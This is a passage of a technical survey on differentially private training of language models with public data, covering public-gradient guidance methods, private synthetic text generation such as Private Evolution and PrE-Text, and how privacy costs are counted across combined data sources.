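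They measured these effects separately only for images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, pretraining raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.1%. Adding images from a generator fitted to the public data to the pretraining set raised it to 72.0%, and also adding them to the training batches raised it to 73.7%. The clipping rule then added 1.1 points, and combining models added another 0.3. If text behaves similarly, much of the fall from 221 to 198 may not come from the clipping rule.

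For GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same text at ε = 1, DOPE-SGD lowered perplexity from 21.23 to 19.09, compared with 15.40 without privacy. The private scores were almost unchanged at ε = 0.25 (21.30 and 19.16). Since quadrupling ε hardly helped either method, DOPE-SGD's advantage probably comes from heavier use of the public 4% rather than from learning more from the private text. A score for GPT-2 trained on that 4% alone would settle this, but Nasr and colleagues do not report one.

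Adding more public text improved results far more than any change to the private steps. When the team used WikiText-3, a much larger collection of similar text, as the public data, pretraining followed by DP-SGD reached a perplexity of 79 at ε = 1, and DOPE-SGD reached 77. Both collections come from Wikipedia, although the team calls this public data "imperfect". Their one test with a distant source used medical images as the public data for CIFAR-10, and their methods added only 0.8 to 1.8 points. Training with their methods also took two to three times as long as with DP-SGD.

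### Reshaping updates with the geometry of public gradients

A model's loss usually rises steeply in some directions and barely changes in others. DP-SGD adds equal noise in every direction, and the noise does the most damage where the loss is steep. Public data can show which directions are steep.

Mirror descent is a variant of gradient descent that takes its steps in coordinates defined by a convex function called the mirror map. Amid and colleagues use the loss on the public data as the mirror map. In linear regression, this amounts to multiplying the noisy private gradient by the inverse of the public loss's curvature matrix. The multiplication is post-processing because it happens after the noise is added.

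Suppose noise pushes the parameters by 0.5 in each of two directions, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature 10. Near the minimum, the loss rises by half the curvature times the squared distance, so under DP-SGD the noise adds 0.125 to the loss in the flat direction and 1.25 in the steep one. Mirror descent divides the push in the steep direction by 10, to 0.05, which cuts the added loss there to 0.0125. Training still makes progress in the steep direction because gradients are larger there for the same distance from the minimum.

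The linear regression theorem guarantees a gain only when the curvature is uneven, and it assumes that public and private examples come from the same distribution. In the paper's example, one direction is flatter than the others, and the privacy error shrinks by a factor of √p for a model with p parameters. With p = 100, this is a tenfold reduction, but it requires about 100,000 public examples and at least as many private ones. With that much private data, the sampling error is about 0.01, while the privacy error of DP-SGD is only about 0.00001/ε². Ignoring constants, the improvement is noticeable only when ε is below about 0.03.

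The exact mirror step takes too much computation for neural networks, so Amid and colleagues approximate it with the weighted average of public and private gradients described earlier. Because this average does not use the curvature explicitly, their gains on Stack Overflow and WikiText-2 are evidence for mixing gradients but only weak evidence for the geometric idea.

Gradient-subspace methods restrict the private update to the main directions of the public gradients. This reduces the norm of the noise but discards any part of the private signal outside those directions.

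Suppose an average private gradient has length 0.5 and half of its squared length lies within the public directions. Projecting onto those directions reduces the signal to 0.35, but if it also reduces the noise from 2 to 0.2, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.25 to about 1.8. If only 1% of the squared length lies there, the signal falls to 0.05, and the same reduction in noise leaves the ratio at 0.25. Mirror descent avoids this failure because it rescales directions without removing any.

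### Guiding gradient-free private training

Per-example gradients take a lot of memory and computing time. Zeroth-order training avoids them by measuring how the loss changes when the parameters move slightly. The training program picks a random direction u and evaluates the loss at θ + λu and θ − λu for a small number λ. If the losses on one example are 2.31 and 2.29 and λ is 0.01, the slope along u is 0.02/0.02 = 1, so the parameters should move backwards along u.

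Each private example contributes one slope, measured along a random direction. The program clips these slopes, averages them and adds noise to the average, which is a single number. The weakness of this method is that a random direction is almost never useful in a model with millions of parameters.

Gong and Li (2025), in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, use public gradients to choose better directions. Their method, PAZO, has three versions:

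- PAZO-M takes a weighted average of the noisy zeroth-order estimate and a public gradient.
- PAZO-P picks u at random from combinations of a few public gradients, between 3 and 10 in the experiments.
- PAZO-S tries a step along each of three public gradients, measures the private loss after each with noise, and takes the step with the lowest loss. It also tries a randomly perturbed copy of the best gradient.

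Clipping bounds how much one example can add to each measurement. When the program measures the same batch k times, it multiplies the noise variance by k, so the privacy loss per step does not change.

The two language tasks paired private data with public data from another source. For classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the public data was 2,000 Amazon product reviews, and the model was an LSTM trained from scratch. For MNLI, the sentence-inference task, the private data was only 512 examples per class, the public data was 100 examples per class from SNLI, another inference dataset, and the model was a pretrained RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy under a privacy guarantee for each example. GEP is a gradient-subspace method, and DPZero is zeroth-order training without public data.

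| Method | IMDB, ε = 0.1 | IMDB, ε = 3 | MNLI, ε = 0.1 | MNLI, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 68.4% | 68.4% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| DP-SGD | 50.0% | 75.5% | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Mirror descent | 71.0% | 76.6% | 56.5% | 72.8% |
| DOPE-SGD | 70.2% | 77.9% | 59.7% | 72.5% |
| GEP | 60.0% | 78.6% | failed | failed |
| DPZero | 59.0% | 63.8% | failed | 62.6% |
| PAZO-M | 73.4% | 73.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% |
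| PAZO-P | 71.0% | 72.7% | 63.5% | 70.3% |
| PAZO-S | 74.6% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 69.0% |

PAZO was best under very strict privacy, and the gradient-based methods were best at ε = 3. On MNLI at ε = 0.1, every gradient-based method did worse than a model trained only on 300 public examples. On IMDB, PAZO's accuracy barely changed when ε rose thirtyfold. PAZO works well under strict privacy because it uses only a few noisy numbers, but these carry little information, so relaxing the guarantee hardly improves accuracy.

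The comparison probably makes PAZO look better than it is. Gong and Li fixed the private batch size at 64 for every method, and DP-SGD does much better with large batches. They also ran each experiment with only one random seed. PAZO's speed advantage is clearer, since a PAZO-M step took about a ninth as long as a DP-SGD step on IMDB and half as long on MNLI. None of these tasks involved next-word prediction.

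PAZO depends heavily on how closely the public data match the private data. On MNLI at ε = 1, PAZO-M reached 75.7% when the public examples came from MNLI, 73.2% when half came from SNLI, and 67.8% when all did. PAZO-P can only use combinations of public gradients, so it has the same limitation as the subspace methods. PAZO-S can move outside those combinations only through its one randomly perturbed candidate.

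Gradient-based methods add noise at every step, even with public guidance. To add noise only once, Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, train a separate network on many public datasets to predict a fine-tuned model's parameters from a summary of a dataset. They summarize a private dataset by converting each example into a short vector, clipping and averaging the vectors, and adding noise to the average. With only 128 private images at ε = 2, this gave better results for an image generator than DP-SGD or other methods guided by public data. They have not tried it on text, and the network would presumably predict unsuitable parameters for a private dataset unlike any of the public ones.

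### When anything can beat two simple baselines

A developer with both public and private data can always discard the private data and train on the public data without noise, or treat all the data as private and train with DP. *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies how much better any method can do than these two simple options.

Their simplest problem is estimating an average of d-dimensional vectors of length at most 1, from n records of which n_pub are public. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is

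min(1/n_pub, d/(n²ε²) + 1/n).

The first term is the error from discarding the private data, and the second is the error from treating everything as private. With a million dimensions, 100,000 records and ε = 1, the two errors are about equal when 10,000 records are public. At ε = 0.1, they are about equal when only 100 are public. The proof that no method does better in the worst case requires ε below roughly 1/log(nd).

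A better method can still improve the constant factor in the error. Lowy and colleagues give private and public records different weights and add only as much noise as the private weight requires. In one of their examples, with 80 public records out of 10,000, the two baselines have nearly equal errors and the best weights reduce the error by a factor of 1.98. This is close to the limit of two under the averaging formula used earlier for mismatch, which never gives an error below half the smaller of the two errors.

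They prove similar limits for training models with convex losses. Their training algorithm uses the weighted average of gradients with a fixed α. In regression and image classification tests, it consistently beat both baselines and mirror descent. Without public pretraining, mirror descent sometimes did worse than training on the public data alone. They did not test language models.

These limits apply to the hardest problem in a broad class, so gains can be much larger on a particular problem with more structure. Examples of such structure are private gradients that lie in a few directions shared with public ones, and the uneven curvature in the theorem of Amid and colleagues. Another example is the two-block task that Ganesh and colleagues built to explain pretraining, which can be solved with both datasets but not with either alone. Whether language modelling has enough of this structure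 is an empirical question. Methods of this kind have improved perplexity by 3% to 10% over pretraining on small, closely matched public sets, which suggests that they have so far exploited only a little of it.

Lowy and colleagues' results for averages and for error on new data, like the regression theorem for mirror descent, assume that public and private records come from the same distribution. Their result for error on the training data allows any public data, but in that setting the public records give no information about the private ones. The guarantee is correspondingly weak, because ignoring the private records adds an error proportional to their share of the data.

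Gong and Li allow the distance between the public and private gradients to be as large as γ at every step. Their error bounds then include a term that grows with γ, and neither longer training nor more private data removes it. Lowy and colleagues list training with out-of-distribution public data as an open question.

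## Synthetic text from publicly trained models

A developer can only select or weight existing public text, such as web pages, forum posts and patents, but a large language model trained on public data can write new text to order, such as messages between friends planning a weekend. The simplest way to make this text resemble the private data is to describe that data in a prompt, which doesn't require using any of it. A developer can also fine-tune the generator on the private text with DP and then sample from it, or collect noisy votes from users' devices for the samples that most resemble the users' own text.

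In each case, developers can use the synthetic text to train any number of models, of any size, with no further privacy loss. They can also read it, which they cannot do with text that stays on users' phones.

### Prompting a public model

Google's keyboard team, which had filtered the web collection C4 with a language model, also used PaLM 2, one of Google's public models, to write new chat. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* describes how the team tried to vary the chat by prompting PaLM 2 to imagine being a person of a given age and gender who is using a given messaging app at a given time of day. The model listed people this person might write to, listed likely topics for each recipient, and then wrote a conversation on each topic.

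This produced about 30 million conversations, but they contained only 79.3% of the 30,000 words in the keyboard model's vocabulary, compared with 99.6% for C4. Pretraining can't teach a model words that never appear in the data, so the team also had PaLM 2 rewrite some of the filtered web pages as phone conversations. These 10 million conversations covered 99.0% of the vocabulary.

The table gives the keyboard model's next-word accuracy on real users' typing after pretraining on each collection, before any private training.

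| Pretraining text | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Filtered C4 | 14.25% | 4.91% |
| Synthetic chat only | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Filtered C4 and synthetic chat | 14.52% | 5.25% |

In India, synthetic chat alone did worse than unfiltered web pages. The prompts did not mention a country, and the team suggests adding one. Combining the synthetic chat with the filtered web pages gave the best accuracy, a relative gain over C4 of 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India. Google's account of the project, *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), credits the 22.8% to synthetic data. However, most of that gain came from using a model to select real web pages, which alone gave a gain of 20.6%.

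Private training on users' phones then narrowed the gap between the pretrained models. In the United States, the model pretrained on the new mixture reached 17% accuracy after about 600 rounds, compared with about 1,100 for the model pretrained on C4. In live tests with the same privacy guarantee and number of rounds, the new model improved the share of words that users changed by 0.64% and typing speed by 0.11%. In India, the improvements were 0.05% and 0.04%. Xu and Zhang call private training on user data "still critical" for launching these models. They also cite improvements of 3% to 13% in key production metrics, but these came from adapting small models to users' typing after pretraining, not from synthetic text.

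Google also used prompts to create data for correcting typing mistakes. Gemini inserted common errors into synthetic sentences, then corrected the results as a check, which gave pairs of faulty and clean text. Zhang and colleagues reweighted these pairs using a small model trained privately on users' phones. Such a model, which Xu and Zhang call a "buttress module", lets private data influence the training of one too large to train on phones.

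### Fine-tuning the generator with DP

A prompt can contain only what the developer already knows about the target. DP fine-tuning lets the generator learn from the private text itself. Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, did this in four steps:

1. Put the name of the task and a label, such as "positive", in front of each private text.
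2. Fine-tune a public model with DP to write the text that follows each label.
3. Give the tuned model labels and sample as many new texts as needed.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the samples, without noise.

The generator had 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were to classify film reviews, business reviews and news articles. Two choices made a large difference. First, the team trained the generator to predict only the words of each text and not the label in front of it. The developer always supplies the label, so learning to predict it would use up part of the noisy training signal unnecessarily. Second, the team used LoRA to train about 20 million added parameters, which raised the final classifier's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points compared with fine-tuning the whole generator.

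Classifiers trained on the synthetic text did about as well as classifiers trained with DP on the real text, and sometimes better. Comparing training settings on the synthetic text also avoids the privacy budget that comparing them on private data would use. Even at ε = 1, the ranking of settings on synthetic text had a correlation of up to 87% with the ranking on real text.

Earlier work had tested this approach with GPT-2, whose pretraining data included some of the benchmark texts treated as private. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this overlap by removing from their pretraining data every sequence of 50 or more tokens that also appeared in a benchmark. But the benchmarks' reviews and news are still ordinary web text, so the experiments do not test severe mismatch between public and private data. Google has since applied the method to training data for on-device safety classifiers, according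 to *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024).

Fine-tuning requires access to the generator's parameters and a great deal of computing. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, reports that it is also impractical on phones, because current federated systems reliably train only models with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (Tan, Xu et al., 2025) reduces the generator to 140 million parameters. A public topic model assigns a topic to each private document, and the documents in each topic are counted with added noise. The small generator is trained with DP to write a document from its topic, and the noisy counts determine how many samples to draw for each topic. The results matched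 or slightly beat those from a DP-tuned generator ten times larger, especially under tight privacy budgets.

A developer can also skip fine-tuning, put private examples into many parallel prompts, and add noise when combining the predictions for each next word. But every generated word uses privacy budget. According to the guide, about 1,000 private examples yield only about 25 texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10.

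### Private Evolution: choosing samples by noisy vote

Private Evolution needs neither the generator's parameters nor any training of the generator. Researchers first developed it for images, and Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE. One round works as follows:

1. The generator writes a pool of candidate texts from a prompt that contains no private data.
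2. An embedding model turns every candidate and every private text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. Each private text counts as one vote for the closest candidate.
4. The program adds random noise to each candidate's total and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy totals.
5. The generator rewrites the survivors, by paraphrasing them or by filling in words that the program has blanked out. The survivors and their new versions form the next pool.

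Suppose 200 people each have one private message, the pool has four candidates, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and two candidates are kept.

| Candidate | True votes | Noise | Noisy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we move lunch to Thursday? | 90 | +7 | 97 |
| Running late, start without me | 60 | −12 | 48 |
| Here is the invoice for March | 38 | +4 | 42 |
| You can see the comet tonight | 12 | +9 | 21 |

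The first two survive, as they would have without noise. The generator might then rewrite the lunch message as "Could we do dinner on Friday instead?", and the next round of votes would show whether that is closer to what people write. One person can change only one total, and only by 1, so one such round gives an ε of about 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and ten rounds give about 1.2.

With only 20 people, the true votes might be 9, 6, 4 and 1. The same noise would turn them into 16, −6, 8 and 10, so the comet message would be kept despite having only one true vote, and the message about running late would be dropped. A larger pool of candidates causes the same problem, because each candidate gets fewer votes on average. One remedy is to group similar candidates and count votes for each group.

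Even so, the noise affects only one total per candidate, whereas DP fine-tuning adds noise to millions of parameters. Voting also takes much less computing. Xie and colleagues needed 1,764 GPU hours to fine-tune GPT-2 Large with DP on Yelp reviews, and 7 more to generate 100,000 synthetic reviews. Aug-PE, also using GPT-2 Large, produced as many reviews in 27 to 139 GPU hours, depending on how many rewrites it made of each surviving review.

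### PrE-Text: voting instead of training on phones

*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) replaces federated training with voting. The server sends the phones embeddings of up to 2,048 candidate texts. Each phone votes for the candidate closest to each of its own texts and adds a share of the noise to its vote counts. A cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the sum over all phones. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from every total and sets negative results to zero, which removes most candidates whose votes come only from noise. A masked language model then makes new versions of the remaining candidates by repeatedly blanking out words and filling them in.

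In the experiments, 1,250 phones cast about 10,000 votes a round, or five per candidate. That is too few to build a large dataset directly, so the server keeps the surviving candidates from all 11 rounds and uses them as examples for LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The server generates each new text by prompting the model with three randomly chosen survivors and a request for something similar. This step is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss and can run until there are two million texts.

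The final model was DistilGPT2, with 82 million parameters, which the team had first fine-tuned on public C4 text. Three of the four private datasets, on jobs, forums and microblogs, also came from C4, but from different websites than the public text. The fourth contained questions and answers about code. The privacy guarantee protects each phone's whole contribution, with δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives next-token accuracy. DP-FTRL, which correlates its noise across rounds, was the better of the two on-device methods the team tested.

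| Training after the public C4 text | ε | Jobs | Forums | Microblogs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.5% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Synthetic text without votes | 0 | 70.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 63.5% |
| On phones, DP-FTRL | 1.29 | 70.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| PrE-Text | 1.29 | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| On phones, DP-FTRL | 7.58 | 70.4% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| PrE-Text | 7.58 | 72.1% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
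| Private text plus imitations of it, no privacy | none | 73.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 68.7% |

PrE-Text had the highest accuracy of the private methods on every dataset at both budgets, though its lead on code at ε = 1.29 was only 0.1 points. It took 11 rounds, while on-device training took 100. In each round of on-device training, a phone had to download and upload all 82 million parameters. With PrE-Text, it downloaded about 800,000 numbers and uploaded 2,048, which cuts downloads by a factor of about 100 and uploads by a factor of about 40,000. PrE-Text also reduced computation on the phone from 3 seconds per text to less than half a second, but it required more computation on the server.

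The accuracy comparison favours PrE-Text in two ways. First, on-device training started from the model in the first row, which had not been trained on LLaMA's synthetic text, even though that text needs no privacy budget. Using that text alone gave slightly better accuracy on microblogs than DP-FTRL did at either budget. A fairer test would add the synthetic text to the pretraining data before training on phones. Second, the population was tiny, so the results do not show which method would be better with the millions of users behind Google's keyboard models.

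Synthetic text can also be used to train models too large for phones. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 synthetic texts generated at ε = 1.29, and its accuracy on the private datasets rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points.

### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple uses a similar procedure on customers' devices. According to *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025), Apple first generates synthetic emails on many subjects, such as an invitation to play tennis, without using any customer's email. It sends embeddings of these emails to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a small sample of the owner's recent emails and reports, with DP, which embedding is closest.

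Apple learns which synthetic emails the devices chose most often overall, but not what any one device chose. If an invitation to play tennis is popular, Apple can add a version about soccer to the next round. It can then use the popular emails to train or test features such as email summaries.

The protections resemble those for Genmoji, Apple's tool for making custom emoji from a written description. In that system, devices sometimes report a random answer instead of the true one, and a phrase becomes visible only when hundreds of people use it. Apple was using the email method in beta software at the time and planned to extend it to summaries for other users who opt in. Its account does not report ε or how much the synthetic emails improved the summaries. In a December 2025 privacy notice, Apple (2025) still limits collection of such trends to people who have agreed to share device analytics.

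### When the generator lacks the target's language

Voting changes which texts survive but does not train the generator. Each private text votes for its nearest candidate, however distant. A hospital's shorthand notes about breathing trouble would vote for the closest tidy paragraph on the subject, and paraphrases of that paragraph would be tidy too. The vote totals would still look normal. To detect the problem, a developer could also collect a noisy average of the distances, which would use some of the privacy budget.

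Xie and colleagues measured this weakness on PubMed abstracts of medical papers from August 2023, which were too recent to be in the generators' pretraining data. The table gives the next-word accuracy of a small BERT-style model trained on each source. Each synthetic set had 2,000 abstracts.

| Training text | ε = 1 | No privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| All 75,316 real abstracts | 30.4% | 47.6% |
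| GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on the real abstracts | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, chosen by votes | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5, chosen by votes | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted without votes | 31.9% | 31.9% |

When both methods used GPT-2 as the generator, fine-tuning beat voting by four points at ε = 1. GPT-2 had little medical knowledge, and choosing among its outputs could not make up for that. GPT-3.5 did much better, but almost all of its advantage was there before voting, which added only half a point at ε = 1. Its accuracy barely depended on ε because so little of it came from the private abstracts. Voting was more useful for matching topics and tone. Without noise, it raised accuracy on Yelp star ratings from 62.3% to 67.9%, and on the research area of peer reviews from 34.4% to 45.4%.

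PubMed is a fairly easy case, since GPT-3.5 could have learned the style from many older abstracts. In the PrE-Text experiments, the first candidates came from C4, as did every private dataset except the code forum. At ε = 1.29, PrE-Text was 4.3 points below the non-private model on the code forum and about one point below it on the other three datasets. Generating two million synthetic texts instead of one million lowered accuracy on the code forum.

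A newer or stronger generator is not always better. In *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) ran Aug-PE without privacy noise on PubMed and on Reddit posts about financial hardship. They then trained a small language model on the output and measured its accuracy on real text.

| Generator | PubMed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.8% | 19.9% |
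| Phi-4 | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.3% | 23.6% |

GPT-4o-mini was the best generator for medical abstracts and the worst for the Reddit posts. There was no noise, so the privacy budget cannot have caused the failures. The prompts may be partly responsible, because the researchers used Aug-PE as a baseline for their own method and may have tuned it less carefully.

In their own method, a separate model rewrites each private post several times, noisy similarity scores determine which rewrite is used, and the generator writes variations of it. This raised accuracy on Reddit with GPT-4o-mini to 32.8%. But the DP noise protects only the choice among the rewrites of each post. The rewrites are generated from the post without noise, so a private detail can pass into the published text. The method therefore lacks Aug-PE's guarantee, and the team relies on filters and simulated attacks for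 the rest of the protection.

Writing the prompts is another difficulty. Xie and colleagues could ask for reviews of steakhouses because they knew what Yelp reviews look like, but Ponomareva and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to write good prompts for sensitive data that nobody may read. They rate Private Evolution's resilience to a gap between the private data and the generator's knowledge as low, and that of DP fine-tuning as high, because fine-tuning changes the generator. A recent variant of Private Evolution also changes the generator. It treats the votes as preferences and trains the generator to favour texts that got more votes, but this requires access to the generator's parameters.

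Even fine-tuned generators have difficulty with structured and long texts. When a private table is written out as text, some of the noisy training signal goes to learning the fixed column names and separators, much as it went to learning the labels in the work of Kurakin and colleagues. Most experiments with private synthetic text have used texts of no more than a few hundred tokens, and the generated texts tend to be shorter than the real ones.

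The guide recommends Private Evolution for developers with fewer than 5,000 private texts or a privacy budget below ε = 1, and DP fine-tuning for those with more than 10,000 texts and a looser budget. Developers can also combine the methods. With a total budget of ε = 10, for example, a developer might use 9 to fine-tune the generator and 1 for a noisy vote that picks the best of its output. A hospital with a few hundred notes in its own shorthand has no good option, because it has too little text for fine-tuning and the generator may never have learned to write such notes.

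## How the privacy cost is counted when data sources are combined

Most methods for using outside data run several steps in sequence, only some of which read private data. Steps that use only public text or the output of an earlier DP step add no privacy loss. The others either use part of the privacy budget or read data from people whose data no other step reads. The table groups the steps of four methods this way and lists the guarantee each team states.

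| Method | Costs nothing | Spends budget | Spends private data instead | Stated guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population expansion, weighted | calculating weights from the noisy word counts | word counts (ε = 0.8), training (ε = 1.2) | source and target users are different people, so the two training stages do not add up | ε = 2 per user |
| Selective pretraining | ranking the public text, pretraining on the top slice | classifier (ε = 0.7 alone), fine-tuning | none | ε = 7.3 per 256-token passage |
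| Distribution matching | scoring public text with the half-trained model, training on the best of it | both halves of private training | each user joins one round only, so training uses 160,000 of 342,000 users | ε = 1.77 or 18.71 per user |
| DP-MixMin | training the proxies, pretraining on the mixture | learning the weights, fine-tuning | 10% to 30% of the private data goes to the weights | ε = 1, 2 or 5 per user or document |

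In distribution matching, the public stage adds no privacy loss even though private training continues after it, because the accounting for private training already allows every round to depend on the noisy results of earlier rounds.

### Splitting the budget or splitting the people

When two steps both need private data, a developer can give each step different people and the full budget, or give both steps everyone and split the budget. The noise in a step is roughly inversely proportional to ε times the number of people, so the two options are nearly equivalent. Suppose 10,000 people take part and the total budget is ε = 1. Setting aside 10% of the people gives the small step 1,000 people at ε = 1, while splitting the budget gives it 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, so the product is 1,000 in both cases. For the large step, the product is 9,000 either way.

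Chen and colleagues compared splitting the people with splitting the privacy budget for DP-MixMin on chest X-rays, and neither was consistently better. The AUC for detecting collapsed lung tissue was 0.747 with the people split and 0.740 with the budget split, a difference within the variation between runs. Splitting the budget has a small advantage because each step uses data from more people, which reduces sampling error. Splitting the budget also remains valid when the developer cannot tell whether the same person appears in both groups.

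### People who belong to both groups

Parallel composition holds only if nobody's data enters more than one of the steps. Suppose a developer trains on typed messages at ε = 2 and then on dictated speech at ε = 2, each with δ = 10⁻⁶. For someone who both types and dictates, basic composition gives ε = 4 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The limit on how much that person's data can change the probability of any outcome rises from a factor of about 7 to about 55. Tighter accounting gives a smaller total because the privacy loss from normally distributed noise grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each stage behaves like a single addition of such noise, the total ε is about 2.9.

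Koga and colleagues avoided the problem by making sure that nobody was in both the source and target groups in their two-stage experiments. In their Reddit data, 14,072 of 117,708 people had written in both the stock forums (the source) and the news forums (the target). The team set the target's share of the population at a tenth, or about 11,800 people. The overlap was about as large as the whole target group, which suggests that most target users were also source users. Removing those people from the target would leave almost nobody to fine-tune on, while ignoring their comments in the stock forums removes only about an eighth of the source's users.

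A phone can enforce this rule itself by recording that it has joined one stage and skipping the other, so the server does not need to learn who uses both applications. Enforcement is harder when the two applications belong to different companies, or when one person owns several devices. Google's guarantee of ε = 8.9 for its Spanish keyboard model applied to each device, so basic composition gives 17.8 for someone who typed Spanish on both a phone and a tablet. If the developer cannot rule out overlap, the reported ε should be the sum.

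### When the privacy units differ

Two ε values can be added only if they apply to the same unit, such as a sequence or a user. Suppose a developer starts from VaultGemma, which has ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and fine-tunes it with ε = 2 for each user. The total for one person is 4 only if that person supplied at most one pretraining sequence. For someone who supplied ten, the standard conversion gives 10 × 2 + 2 = 22.

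The conversion increases δ even faster than ε. For k sequences, δ becomes k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ten sequences give a δ of about 0.07, and twelve give a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. Analyses tailored to the noise give tighter bounds, but still no meaningful guarantee for a person with hundreds of sequences. To provide one, the developer has to clip each person's combined contribution and add noise to match during training.

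In the experiments on Enron mail, Yu and colleagues protected single passages, while Chen and colleagues protected whole people. With about 70,000 passages and 148 people, the average employee would account for several hundred passages, so the studies' ε values of 7.3 and 1 are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues used only sent-mail folders because received messages, forwarded messages and duplicated threads have several authors, but a sent reply can still quote someone else.

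Many papers are vague about the unit of privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues note in their guide to private synthetic data that most papers on synthetic text do not discuss it, which suggests that the guarantee covers single examples. Ramesh and colleagues do state a unit for their GPT-J experiments, but they describe it in one place as a sequence of 512 tokens and in another as a whole document. These are the same only if every document fits into one sequence.

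Even protection for each user may be too narrow for text. If ten friends type the same address while planning a party, removing one friend's data still leaves nine copies. The guarantee for the address is about ten times weaker than the guarantee for each friend. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a proposal to protect each secret instead, however many people know it. This requires knowing which pieces of text are secrets and who has repeated them.

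Two guarantees may also define neighbouring datasets differently. In some papers, one dataset becomes its neighbour when a record is added or removed, and in others when a record is replaced. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so ε = 2 under the first definition can be as much as 4 under the second.

### Random sampling that phones cannot provide

Amplification by sampling assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Nearly all training programs instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, so each record appears exactly once per pass, but teams often report the privacy cost calculated for Poisson sampling.

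The difference can be large. The table compares ε for the earlier example (a million records, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶) with its value when the records are processed in a fixed order that the attacker knows. The fixed-order figures come from a formula in *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which treats E passes over the data as a single addition of noise with the noise multiplier divided by √E.

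| Passes over the data | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with a known fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 97 |

Shuffling picks one of the fixed orders at random, so its ε is never above the right-hand column, but exact values are hard to calculate. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that for one pass the true ε can be well above the Poisson figure, and *Scalable DP-SGD* extended the result to many passes. The gap is largest when the noise multiplier is small. Developers who shuffle but report the Poisson figure therefore overstate their privacy. Two 2026 papers, *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, still describe shuffling as what practical implementations do.

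When the data sits on a server, the remedy is to use Poisson sampling, but this produces batches of varying size, and specialised chips need batches of constant size. Chua and colleagues set a maximum somewhat above the expected size, drop random examples from batches that exceed it, and fill smaller ones with dummy examples of zero weight. They adjust the privacy calculation for the rare oversized batch. At the same noise level, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling.

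The server cannot sample phones properly because it does not choose which ones are available. In population expansion, Koga and colleagues calculate ε = 2 as if every phone joined each round with the same fixed probability. Their model of waiting times fits this assumption because it treats every phone as equally likely to become available next. In practice, phones that charge every night will be available far more often than phones that charge twice a week, and an attacker may know which are which.

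DP-FTRL, from *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, reduces the noise without relying on amplification. After any number of rounds, the model depends on the sum of all updates so far, so DP-FTRL reduces the noise in that running total. If fresh noise is added in every round, the noise in the total after 1,600 rounds is 40 times as large as in one round. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the total of each block of rounds, using blocks of 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 1,024 rounds. The server then builds each running total from as few blocks as possible. For example, it gets the total of the first seven rounds by adding the blocks for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7.

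In a run of 1,600 rounds, no total needs more than 10 blocks. Each user's update falls into up to 11 blocks, so each block needs √11, or 3.3, times as much noise to give the same protection. The noise in the total is therefore at most about 10 times (√10 × 3.3) that of a single round, instead of up to 40 times. This holds even if an attacker chooses the order in which people arrive.

DP-FTRL replaces the assumption about sampling with a limit on how often each person takes part. Wang and colleagues used the strictest limit, one round per person, by choosing a different 100 users in each round. Population expansion could not do the same, because 2,000 rounds of 5,000 users require ten million participations, or an average of ten per person in a population of one million.

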